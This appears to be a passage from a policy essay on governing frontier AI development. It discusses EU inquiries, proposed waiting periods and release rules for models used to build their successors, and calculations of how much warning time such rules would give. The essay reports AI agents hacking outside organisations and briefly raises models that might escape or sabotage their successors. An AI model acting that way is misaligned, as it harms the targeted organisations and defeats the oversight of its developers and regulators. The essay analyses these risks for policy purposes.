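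Kwon and Casper think that research aimed at building commercial models shouldn't qualify for the scientific exemption. But the code of practice requires detailed reports only when a company places a model on the market. If a model is used only internally, Kwon and Casper expect regulators to see mainly general safety policies and reports of serious incidents.

Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported in October that the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information after their agents hacked outside organisations. The Commission had apparently found the documents the companies volunteered insufficient. Its first requests to leading developers cover security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models.

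By December 6 the Commission had not opened a formal investigation. A spokesperson said it was still assessing the replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). Bloomberg's sources expected proceedings in December or January, with possible fines of up to 3 per cent of annual sales. They thought the incidents might count as failures of risk assessment during internal research, but some lawyers doubt that the Act covers such research. If it is found to do so, the Commission would have much stronger grounds to ask about unreleased models before an accident.

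### Two rules on timing

Amodei proposes a mandatory waiting period before a significantly more capable model can help improve future frontier models. It would last perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it. As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a 14-day period for each model that advances the frontier.

A waiting period gives people time to examine a model before it speeds up research, but it doesn't tell outsiders that the model exists. Patel would therefore require companies to release a model to the public for at least 90 days before using it to build its successor. Companies could still take time before the release to add safeguards. Patel hopes the rule would alert governments, expose faults in the models and stop one company from secretly gaining too much power.

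The 90-day rule wouldn't guarantee 90 days between model generations. A company could keep using its older models to build the successor, and might finish before the newest model's 90 days were up. How much the rule delays the successor depends on how much more the newest model would have helped than the older ones.

Suppose a new model would let the company do research 25 per cent faster than the old one. During a 14-day wait, the company would still do work that would have taken 11.2 days with the new model (14/1.25), so it would lose only 2.8 days. During a 90-day wait, it would lose 18 days.

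The AI Futures Project has modelled the effect in more detail. Lifland reports that a 60-to-90-day wait would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. A 14-day wait would delay the first by about two weeks and the second by about four. The estimates are very uncertain, and the figures for the longer wait assume that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every improvement to a model, however small.

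Anthropic has delayed the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Amodei called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland's group estimates that the delay would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, although the group thinks its model slightly understates the effect. Other research continues during the pause. Anthropic also used the time to find and fix more than 18,000 security problems, so the delay may have made its systems safer even if it gained little time.

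### Misuse, rivals and enforcement

Releasing a model also gives criminals access to it. Patel responds that a model too dangerous to release is also too dangerous to use for building its successor, and that the safeguards needed for release are also needed for the company's own research. This argument is persuasive for a model that might escape or sabotage its successors. It is weaker for misuse, because a model that obeys its users might be fairly safe when used by a few hundred trusted researchers but dangerous when available to a billion strangers.

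Companies could release a restricted version. In Patel's example, Anthropic could use Mythos for AI research only if Fable, the version with more safeguards, was also available to the public. He would let the public version refuse advanced AI research so that foreign rivals couldn't use it to build better models. But customers then couldn't test the ability that the waiting period is meant to control. They might notice better general reasoning, but only evaluators with access to the unrestricted version could measure how much it speeds up AI research.

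Foreign rivals are also a problem for Amodei's rule, since they could keep using their newest models while American companies waited. He argues that the United States has enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions and can slow China in other ways. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees and supports three bills that Amodei backs, including one on chip security. Amodei also opposes a federal law that would broadly prevent states from setting stricter rules.

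Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, objects that Anthropic won't adopt the longer wait unless its competitors do. He calculates that even with six more generations of Claude before humans lost control, and no progress during the waits, waiting 14 days each time would gain only 84 days. Because research would continue with the older models, the gain would be about 17 days with the 25 per cent speed-up in the earlier example.

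*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race?* suggests that China might accept a rule requiring companies to share their internal models, because it would help the laboratories that are behind. Inspectors would only have to check that a model available to a company's researchers was also available to its rivals. That is easier than checking how much computing power a country uses, but it wouldn't prove that the company isn't hiding a better model.

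A company could also offer the public a weakened model or charge so much that almost nobody used it. Regulators could set a maximum price and compare the public version with the internal one, but the comparison would require inside access. Amodei's rule would also be hard to check without evaluators inside the company. Companies have long used AI to make calculations more efficient and filter training data, so someone must decide when such help becomes research that the waiting period forbids.

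### Faster reporting or slower progress

The warning-time formula lets readers compare the effects of prompt reports and slower progress. The table starts from the earlier case, with a 12-point margin, progress of 3 points a month and a three-month lag.

| Policy | Progress (points a month) | Lag (months) | Warning time |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 3 | 3 | 12/3 − 3 = 1 month |
| Report abilities within 15 days | 3 | 0.5 | 12/3 − 0.5 = 3.5 months |
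| Slow progress by a third | 2 | 3 | 12/2 − 3 = 3 months |
| Do both | 2 | 0.5 | 12/2 − 0.5 = 5.5 months |

Reporting within 15 days adds two and a half months of warning, slightly more than slowing progress by a third would add. It would probably be far less of a burden on the company, although readers would have to trust and understand the report. In the earlier example, waiting 90 days before using one new model would add only 18 days of warning. The wait would add more if several generations arrived before the danger, or if each new model sped up research by much more than 25 per cent.

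Faster reporting can add at most three months of warning, the length of the original lag. Even with immediate reports, outsiders would have only four months, too little for most legislation. For a government to have three years, progress would have to slow to a third of a point a month, one-ninth of the assumed rate.

Lifland and his colleagues think safety may require a slowdown of many years. They don't expect a year or two to be enough for researchers to learn with high confidence how to make superintelligent AI safe, and they note that America's lead over China is much shorter than the slowdown they want. They would therefore pause AI research as soon as possible and try to negotiate an international agreement. If China clearly refused, they would resume development as slowly as they could without falling behind, while trying to slow China too. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and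 undesirable, partly because he believes companies can build AI safely and doesn't want authoritarian states to build it first.
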